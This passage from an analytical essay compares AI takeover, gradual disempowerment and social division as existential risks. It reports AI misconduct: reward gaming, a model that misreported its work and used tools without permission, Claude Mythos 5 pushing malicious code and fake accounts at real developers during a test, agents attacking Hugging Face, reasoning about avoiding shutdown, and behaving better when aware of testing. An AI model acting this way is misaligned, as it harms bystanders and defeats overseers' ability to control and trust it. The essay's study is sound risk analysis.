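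She also responds to the objection that her model is too complex to predict anything. She argues that the complexity makes it more realistic, and that regulators could watch for warning signs in many sectors at once, as financial regulators do. This proposal is sensible, but it doesn't yet help us judge whether this kind of collapse is more likely than a takeover.

### Losing influence without a fight

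Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that an existential catastrophe could happen without any collapse, if humanity lost control of its future while the economy grew and nobody fought. They begin by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well.

Part of the answer is that people steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting companies. The authors think the larger part is that the systems can't run without people. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas supply it, and because the customer's own job pays for it. Wages and other payments for labor have made up around 60 percent of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. Companies therefore have to respond to what people want, even if the people running them have no concern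 for others.

AI could end this dependence. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that lets faster and cheaper software decide. Young people have less reason to spend years learning a skill that software will soon have, so human skills decline before software replaces them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less need to please its citizens. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse these changes.

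Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this could end. In the milder one, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a state income, but have little say in what the economy produces. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Either could be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, although only the harsher one would necessarily involve deaths.

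In a slow collapse, people hand authority to AI systems one decision at a time, each for an ordinary reason such as saving money. This is not a takeover in the usual sense, because no AI system has to seek power or deceive anyone. It isn't division either, since a friendly, united country could do the same. Division could still contribute, because reversing the process would take cooperation between companies and between countries, and rivals are unlikely to hold back if they expect to fall behind. If people eventually tried to take their authority back and AI systems stopped them, the process would end as a takeover.

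The argument assumes that AI will be able to do nearly all human work better and more cheaply, and that its owners can't or won't keep directing it on humanity's behalf. The authors expect AI work to become too fast, large and complex for close oversight. If they are wrong about that, the likelier result is a world run by a few rich owners, which is a danger from humans rather than from AI.

### Where is the resistance?

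Both theories describe societies that do remarkably little to save themselves. This is the central objection of Jedlička (2026), of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, in *Why do we need social singularity?* Jedlička argues that both theories include only positive feedback, which pushes a process further in the direction it is already going. He says they leave out negative feedback, which counteracts the process, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in a warm room.

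In a society, people supply the negative feedback. Workers who lose their jobs can form unions, voters can elect politicians who promise limits, and some people will turn to sabotage. Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He also doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government keeps tighter control over how companies use AI.

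His objection is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh. In her account, citizens resist surveillance and riot after the blackout, and her diagram of an accumulative collapse allows for temporary recoveries. But the resistance she describes only makes matters worse, and no one in her 2040 scenario wins an election by promising to fix the power grid.

Kulveit and colleagues have a stronger defense. According to Jedlička, they assume that AI-equipped security forces would prevent a revolution. Earlier rulers needed people to work and fight for them, which gave those people some power over their rulers. A government with automated factories and police would not depend on people in this way.

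The Luddites are a poor precedent for successful resistance. Britain sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. Hollywood's writers did better in 2023, when studios still needed them. They went on strike for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance is likely to work only while people remain hard to replace, so it matters whether they act before AI reaches its full abilities.

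### An upheaval before the technology

Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses humans and progress becomes too fast to follow. Jedlička thinks the expectation of such a point might cause a break in society, whether or not AI ever reaches it, and he proposes the term "social singularity" for that break. The reaction has to be strong enough to change how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest doesn't qualify.

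In a bank run, a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, a country could have a revolution over a superintelligence that nobody was close to building. The belief that superintelligence is coming could also prevent it, if people are frightened enough to stop AI from reaching that point.

Jedlička imagines two hostile camps. "AI-loyalists" depend on the industry for their income or are attached to AI companions, while "anti-AI radicals" have lost their jobs or their sense of control. He leaves the outcome open. Radicals might turn on AI companies and researchers, loyalists might turn on those who want limits, or a government might crush the unrest and make the existing order harder to change.

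The idea's weakness is that it fits almost any outcome. A peaceful treaty, a civil war and a police crackdown could all count as a social singularity, and Jedlička says its timing and character are hard to predict. He gives good reasons to expect a reaction but little basis for judging how violent it would be.

### Does resistance reduce the danger?

Peaceful resistance should make gradual disempowerment less likely, because that process depends on people accepting each step. It could also reduce the danger of takeover if it gave researchers more time to make AI safe. But resistance might add to the danger by starting a conflict that would not otherwise have happened.

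Civil violence over AI could kill many people, but like other civil wars it would probably be too small to count as a global catastrophe. A government might also use AI to put down the resistance and then never give up that power. This could create a permanent tyranny, which would be a case of AI misuse.

A war between countries is the more serious possibility at the global scale. The expectation of superintelligence might give one nuclear power a reason to attack another, which old ethnic hatreds seldom do. A government that believed its rival would soon have unbeatable power might bomb the rival's data centers while it still could, even if the rival's project was going to fail.

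Governments have faced similar choices over nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 because it feared a future Iraqi bomb. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first weapons test, but decided against it. These cases suggest that fear of a future weapon can lead to an attack, and that leaders are more careful when the target is a large country that could fight back.

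Resistance can therefore make an existential catastrophe less likely while making a mass-casualty event more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 4 percent chance of a takeover that is permanent and kills millions. Resistance lowers this to 3 percent but adds a 2 percent chance of a war over AI that kills at least a million people, and 1 percent of such wars are existential. The chance of a mass-casualty event then rises from 4 percent to about 5 percent, while the chance of an existential catastrophe falls from 4 percent to about 3 percent.

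### American opinion in 2026

The United States is a good place to look for the beginnings of a social singularity, because many of the leading AI companies are there and their researchers publicly warned of disaster in September 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported on a poll from later that month. Other polls suggest that the rise in concern was smaller, or at least began earlier. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that concern was already climbing by August. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

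Pollsters also asked whether AI was developing too fast. YouGov asked in May (YouGov, 2026) and again in July. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll by AP-NORC, a research center of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago.

| Poll | All adults saying "too fast" | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May | 71% | 77% | 68% |
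| YouGov, July | 63% | 68% | 56% |
| Labow, September | 64% | 76% | 54% |

These figures show no surge in September. The fall between May and July may not be real either, because everyone counted in May gave an answer, while about a tenth of those counted in July did not. The gap between the parties did grow, from 9 points in May to 12 in July and 22 in September. Some of that growth could come from comparing different pollsters, but other results also show a widening political divide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026, those shares were 61 and 44 percent.

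Americans have started to divide over AI along party lines, mostly because liberals have become more worried. They disagree about a risk, which is different from hating the people who disagree with them. The parties still agree on a good deal. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of adults supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it.

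The sharpest disagreement over slowing AI is between leaders. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump opposed one because he feared that China would gain an advantage. This doesn't match Jedlička's two camps, since he expected AI entrepreneurs to defend the technology's expansion. More than half of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, even though Trump opposed slowing it. The largest group of adults in Labow's figures, 39 percent, trusted neither party to handle AI well.

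Voters can also believe AI is dangerous without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken around the start of June. Of these voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. By October, data centers had become prominent in major election races, according to Ortutay and Sanders. A Minnesota truck driver told them that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Fights over jobs and local building projects can be bitter, but elections and unions often settle them.

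Americans in the Quinnipiac poll answered almost the same question that divides the experts. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. These figures measure public fear, not how likely either outcome is. "Humans using AI to do harm" also includes weapons, crime and oppression, so the result is stronger evidence that people fear misuse in general than that they fear division.

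### Does AI deserve moral concern?

A dispute over whether AI systems can suffer might be harder to settle than one about jobs, because each side could see the other as cruel or dangerous. In a 2023 survey by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, one in five American adults said some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have experiences. The philosopher Jonathan Birch warned in 2024 of deep social splits between people who think AI is being exploited and people who think that belief is a delusion.

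AI companies already disagree about this in public. In August 2025, Anthropic gave some versions of Claude the ability to end abusive conversations, partly in case the models' welfare matters. The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious. He feared that people would campaign for its rights, creating a new source of division.

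Jedlička's account of human attachment suggests how such a campaign could grow. He cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. Other people may feel that AI companions and caregivers restrict their freedom, and rebel against them. Two camps could plausibly form this way, but so far the argument is mostly among companies and philosophers, and people who love their chatbots have not formed anything like a mass movement.

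### Violence so far

The resistance that Jedlička lists is mostly peaceful, including hunger strikes, union campaigns and attempts to spoil the data that companies use to train AI. There has been some violence too. In April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Days earlier, someone had fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor and left a note that said "No data centers". Nobody was hurt in either attack.

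People have also used violence against a technology that didn't exist yet. In 2011, a Mexican group sent a parcel bomb that injured two professors at a university near Mexico City. The group's manifesto warned that tiny self-copying machines could one day consume the Earth. The attack is close to what Jedlička means by a reaction to an expected technology, but it was far from a social singularity because it did not redirect nanotechnology research.

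Attacks like these could become more common if more people believe that AI will kill everyone. So far they have come nowhere near causing mass death, because the attackers have had no army, militia or government behind them. Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown could be more dangerous than any of the attacks. If the American and Chinese governments each believe that the other will gain a decisive advantage by developing AI faster, they have the means to turn a disagreement over AI into a war.

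## The case that AI takeover is the greater danger

An AI takeover would not require a war, or even much hostility between people. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the best-known argument for expecting one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divided it into six premises and estimated how likely each was to come true by 2070, assuming that the ones before it did:

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
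|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look useful | 40% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
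| This loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six estimates gives a probability of about 5 percent. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall figure to more than 10 percent.

The agents he had in mind outperform the best humans at some kinds of work that bring real power, such as science, engineering, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. A chess program can beat any human and plan many moves ahead, but it isn't such an agent, because skill at chess brings no real power and the program has no information about the world beyond the board.

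Multiplying several fairly high probabilities can give a low one, so a long chain of premises can make almost any conclusion look unlikely. Carlsmith therefore also stated the argument in reverse, as a list of ways humanity could escape. Perhaps nobody will be able to build such agents, or aligned ones will be no harder to build than misaligned ones, or the misaligned ones will never get far enough to matter. Anyone who puts the risk at 1 percent has to believe there is a 99 percent chance that at least one of these will happen.

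### Capable agents and the race to build them

Capable agents are much harder to dismiss now than they were in 2022. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could hardly produce a sensible line of code four years earlier but now does most of the programming at the leading AI developers. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model kept up a single unauthorized attack for 34 hours. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, which helped change the views of the researcher Paul Christiano.

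Companies have obvious reasons to build such agents. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf criticizes Amodei, but both think commercial competition can make serious harm more likely.

Rivalry between countries adds to the pressure. Christiano fears that if American companies slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. According to Constantin, Christiano claimed that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms, which he thinks could take six to 12 months.

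A company can resist these incentives, but so far the leading ones have offered little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Anthropic later promised to wait 14 days after training each record-setting model before using it for research on improving future AI. The mathematician Olle Häggström was nearly speechless at how short this was. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes for the sake of argument that we are six model generations away from the most dangerous capabilities, in which case the waiting periods would add up to 12 weeks.

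Treating capable agents and strong incentives as certain, while keeping Carlsmith's other estimates, raises his total from 5 percent to about 10 percent. The remaining disagreement must be about whether the agents will be misaligned and what they could do if they were.

### Would a more intelligent system have better aims?

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding the behavior they want, because they can't write an aim in directly, and a system may learn something else. In specification gaming, the system does what its developers rewarded instead of what they meant. Hadshar describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to get the highest score by going in circles, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race.

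In goal misgeneralization, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in other situations. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right end.

In 2023, Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming, but no case in which it had led to catastrophe. She found few examples of goal misgeneralization, and those were open to other interpretations. Making AI more capable won't necessarily solve either problem. In one study she cites, agents with a badly specified goal departed further from what people wanted as they became more capable, and the change was sometimes sudden.

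Franzen believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. Intelligence helps a system work out how to reach its goal and what people care about, but the system can know what people care about without caring about it too, as a good con artist does with his victims.

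The thesis is only about what is possible, so it can't show that a highly intelligent AI would probably be indifferent to people. Companies train their models on human writing and then to behave decently, so the models are very unlikely to end up with random goals. Franzen could be right that future systems will value humanity, but that would be because of their training rather than their intelligence, and the training might fail.

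#### The model OpenAI did not release

In autumn 2026, OpenAI had a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that was more capable than its predecessor and less aligned. The company had planned to launch it in October. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) described it as better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model.

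Carlsmith expects misaligned systems to be attractive enough that people use them anyway, and GPT-6.1 Astra is mixed evidence for his argument. It was attractive because it did more work with less supervision, and its flaws show that alignment does not automatically improve with ability. But OpenAI's tests found the problem, and the company gave up a product because of it.

The same precaution might not work against a system that behaved well in tests and badly afterward. It also depends on every leading developer being willing to accept its downsides. OpenAI expects its next models to be even more capable. In the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano says fixing flawed rewards should help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems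 will find a solution as they become more capable, which means relying on them before anyone knows how to make sure they are reliable.

### Power as a means to an end

Misalignment alone doesn't produce a takeover, since a misaligned system might make little effort or have a harmless goal. Some systems might still seek power because resources help with almost any goal, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. More money and computers would help a system prove theorems or sell shoes, and it could do neither once switched off.

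A toy example shows why an AI might avoid being switched off. Suppose it can bring about ten outcomes, one by letting people switch it off and nine by staying on. If its goal is equally likely to favor any of the ten, there is a 90 percent chance that it does best by staying on. Hadshar mentions formal proofs of results like this. They are weaker evidence about real systems, whose goals are not random and which don't always find the best plan.

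Huemer doubts that AI would have motives of its own, and without motives it would have no reason to seize power. Sienicki and Sienicki reply that the danger doesn't depend on consciousness, hostility or any wish to do harm. A system only has to choose actions that improve its chances of completing a task, and more resources or freedom of action may improve those chances. They add that this won't be true of every capable AI.

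Huemer's doubt still has some force, because an aim borrowed from a user may end when the job ends. A system whose only aim is to finish a report by Friday has little use for permanent control of the world. The takeover argument requires at least some systems to have aims broad and lasting enough to make such control worthwhile. Amodei has criticized it for assuming that AI will be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". A commenter in the online discussion *on the adolescence of technology* replied that this is a carefully argued conclusion, not a hidden assumption, but no experiment has settled the question.

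#### What Claude Mythos 5 did

In 2023, Hadshar knew of no public example of an AI system seeking power in a misaligned way. The closest case since then occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models. AISI had set agents a hacking challenge to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network built for the test. The instructions mistakenly said that the intended route was forbidden, which made the task very difficult or impossible to complete within the rules (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

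Some agents then went outside the test. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm, iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

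AISI's researchers then replayed the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people.

That second finding is the most relevant to Franzen's hope. Mythos 5 could recognize the harm but frequently attacked anyway, so its understanding did not reliably govern its behavior. This does not show that the model is indifferent to people. It may have reasoned inconsistently, as people do when they want to finish a job, and a more capable model might either refrain more consistently or attack more consistently.

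The setting was also unusual. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had turned internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. Anthropic still called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". In replays, newer Claude models began the same attack far less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the newer models being more aware that they were in a test. If awareness is the reason, the improvement might not carry over to ordinary use.

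It is hard to tell how common such behavior is. Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. Yet when Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' work, it found only four incidents of comparable severity, not counting the one at AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes these four, in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems during hacking tests. Their actions were more excusable than those of Mythos 5 because they had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection.

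The two figures are compatible because in most of the 481 million records the model probably had no opportunity or reason to attack anyone, while the AISI test combined a nearly impossible task with an open internet connection. The search also relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million records flagged by an earlier scan, and it may have missed something.

These incidents support the claim that developers can build misaligned agents that still look useful. They also show an agent seeking unauthorized access because it would help with its task, which is what instrumental convergence predicts on a small scale. But Mythos 5 was trying to retrieve data that its testers had told it to find. Nobody has observed a system seeking lasting control over people, and the idea that a later one would is an inference from this behavior and from the theory.

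### From breaking rules to taking control

In the largest incident of the summer, many of OpenAI's internal agents went onto the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026). Based on this incident, Amodei warned in September that AI could take over the internet within six to 12 months. In the passage quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), he describes a more capable swarm with similar misalignment that would use a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

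That would be an enormous disaster, but still smaller than the one in Carlsmith's fourth premise, which sets the threshold at a trillion dollars of damage. It would fall even further short of a permanent loss of human control, because people could shut down data centers, disconnect networks and rebuild from backups, though at great cost.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that intelligence alone is not enough for a takeover. An AI acting on its own would also need access to important systems, a way to keep operating when people tried to stop it, good strategic judgment, and weak safeguards around it. A highly intelligent system that runs in one closely watched building, with no outside connection, lacks most of these.

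Christiano is less reassured by this. He thinks AI systems may soon do AI research well enough to produce a rapid series of better systems, known as an intelligence explosion. According to Patel's summary, he thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data center could become so capable that humans would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Its makers would also want to connect it to the outside world, because it would earn them nothing while isolated.

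#### Could other AI systems defend us?

Franzen's other reason for optimism is that humanity would have AI systems of similar power on its side. This is a better argument than his claim about intelligence, and the summer's events offer some support for it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face defended itself using GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, according to a headline listed by Constellation Research. A rogue system that is slightly more capable than its rivals may be unlikely to defeat all of them, along with the people and armies working with them.

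AI systems would be a weaker defense against a hostile AI if they had the same flaw. Most leading companies train their models in similar ways, and Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced problems in models from several providers. If those problems persist in more powerful systems, the AI systems people rely on for defense may be unreliable in the same situations.

The risk of takeover also depends on how far ahead the leading system is. Several evenly matched systems could keep one another in check, but an intelligence explosion might put one developer's models far ahead of everyone else's within months. Franzen's argument is therefore strongest if progress is gradual and widely shared, and Christiano's if it is sudden. Both scenarios are possible, but the pace of AI progress in 2026 makes it harder to assume there will be plenty of time.

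### The warnings of autumn 2026

The public alarm began in early September, when Jacob Coxon resigned after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes his prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and gain real power and resources. Evan Hubinger estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, and added that Anthropic was "trying its best". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable".

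Christiano gave a more precise warning in November, when he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. He used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, where he invented the method of training models from human feedback.

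Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after. Even if nobody died, he said, a takeover would end human self-determination.

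He compared the risk over three years to a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible, but he hopes the actual risk is lower because governments might intervene. On Patel's podcast a few days later, he put the risk over the next year at closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and the chance of superintelligence within that year at about a third if the industry does not slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, dividing 10 percent by one third gives such a system roughly a 30 percent chance of taking over within the year. This estimate is rough, because he also said the risk would be well above 10 percent if companies raced ahead without precautions.

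The September and November warnings are about different events. Hubinger warned of everyone dying, Christiano of humans losing control, and Amodei of hijacked computers. Combining them into a single expert prediction would overstate how much the experts agree. Where they do agree, their four warnings are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because they have worked at the same few companies and read the same arguments.

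On the other hand, these people know the field well, and some of them have worked with systems that the public has not seen. Christiano says he changes his view in response to evidence, and he calls the previous three to six months "extremely alarming". Nobody has a record of predicting AI takeovers, so there is no way to check whether his estimate of 10 percent is more accurate than someone else's 1 percent.

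Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train and examine their models, and on whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He therefore objects to treating it as a fixed probability. Christiano's figures fit this view, since they change with the speed of development. Forecasting takeover depends partly on predicting what companies and governments will do about the danger. If a warning persuades them to act, they could prevent the takeover it predicted.

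### Does the story serve the industry?

The science writer Philip Ball thinks the public should ask where these warnings come from before it argues about their numbers. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. He says technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men who build things beyond ordinary understanding, and that calling the technology dangerous is a way to make it sound powerful. Journalists then assume that the people who make AI must know best.

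AI executives have commercial interests that are reasons not to take their word for how dangerous a product is, or for which rules would make it safe. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it down, and a slowdown could help the leading company keep its lead. Talk of world-changing power may also impress investors.

But Ball's own history of the idea makes it hard to see as mainly an industry product. He mentions Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings, which came years before ChatGPT, from people who were not selling AI. Some recent warnings also go against the AI companies' interests. Coxon gave up his job, and Christiano is asking OpenAI to stop some of its most valuable research. Häggström, who works outside the industry, complains that Amodei is doing far too little about the danger.

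If a company exaggerates a danger to attract investors, its statements become poor evidence, but the danger could still be real. AISI's evidence is more useful than any executive's essay because a government body collected it and it embarrassed the company whose model was involved. Ball's criticism is a good reason to give insiders' probabilities less weight and to focus on Carlsmith's premises, which outsiders can examine.

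### Why a takeover has fewer steps left

The main reason to consider takeover the greater existential danger is that permanent control by AI systems would itself be a catastrophe, because humanity would lose its say over its own future. Carlsmith gave a 95 percent probability that such a takeover would be an existential catastrophe, leaving 5 percent for a world in which AI systems are in charge but humanity's prospects turn out well anyway.

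AI-driven social division is a much less direct path to human catastrophe than AI takeover. It would have to lead to something like a war between great powers, the war would have to become a global catastrophe, and the survivors would have to be unable to rebuild. By poppinfresh's estimates, no more than about one in 35 serious great-power wars would end humanity.

Comparing one in 35 with 95 percent slightly overstates the gap. Carlsmith's fifth premise already requires the loss of control to be permanent, which is the hardest part of making any catastrophe existential. A takeover that people reversed after a year would not qualify, however many had died. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and conditions, so an argument for extinction must also show why none of them would survive. Hubinger's prediction therefore requires more to go wrong than Christiano's.

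The missing steps should matter less to someone who cares mainly about deaths in the next ten years, because a takeover might leave people alive. That person should care more about whether AI systems could and would take control at all, since the evidence from 2026 shows agents breaking rules to complete their tasks but not trying to take control of people.

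## The view that humans could destroy themselves without AI

Long before any AI could write a sentence, people had enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions of one another. This fact comes up often in arguments about AI, and people draw three quite different conclusions from it:

- Humans don't need AI to destroy themselves, so the fear of AI is misplaced.
- AI adds to a danger that already exists, and most of that danger would remain without it.
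- AI might lower the danger, so slowing AI down has a cost.

All three depend on how dangerous the world would be without AI.

### Close calls in 1962 and 1983

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, and by some accounts the captain thought war had begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, reportedly talked him out of it. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

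In *#72*, a podcast episode about Ord's *The Precipice*, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) mention a stranger story from the same year. An American airman claims that a lieutenant refused to abort his missile launch during a false alarm, and that two airmen from another launch site were sent running through a tunnel with orders to shoot the lieutenant if he kept refusing.

On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he doubted that a real attack would begin with so few. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and relations between the superpowers were terrible.

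Hostility made an American attack easier to believe in, though it did not cause the satellite error. The 1983 case is therefore evidence that ordinary division can make a technical fault more dangerous, even without AI. As with the false report about a Chinese ship in 2026, people caught the machine's mistake in time.

Near misses are hard to turn into a probability, because in each case something prevented nuclear war. The absence of such a war gives a rough upper limit on the yearly risk. Rival countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and in those 77 years nobody has fought a nuclear war. If the risk had been 5 percent every year, the world would have had only a 2 percent chance of avoiding one (0.95⁷⁷). At 1 percent a year, it would have had a 46 percent chance. The record therefore makes a very high yearly risk unlikely, but it is consistent with a risk of 1 percent a year, which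 adds up to almost 10 percent per decade.

### Nuclear weapons without a treaty

Diplomacy has done little lately to reduce that risk. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, according to RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that, for the first time since 1972, no treaty caps these weapons.

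Vladimir Putin had offered to keep respecting the main limits while the two countries negotiated a new agreement. Donald Trump declined, and his secretary of state called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that no such negotiations are under way.

The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated a line from 1985, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps toward limits in their statement. One hopeful sign was that Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it joins any talks. But the next day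 Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds for speaking of a renewed arms control dialogue, according to Lenta.ru's *Ryabkov Assesses the Possibility of Continuing Nuclear Disarmament Talks* (2026, in Russian).

A limit on warheads matters more for how many people a war would kill than for preventing a false alarm like the one in 1983, which could have happened with arsenals of almost any size. The estimated famine grows steeply with the number of weapons used. The end of the treaty also leaves each side knowing less about the other's forces, which encourages both to plan for the worst.

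### Ord's estimates

Ord's *The Precipice* has the best-known set of figures for comparing these dangers with AI. They are his best guesses at the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, counted from about 2020:

| Danger | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
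| Other known human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Human-made dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Everything together | 1 in 6 |

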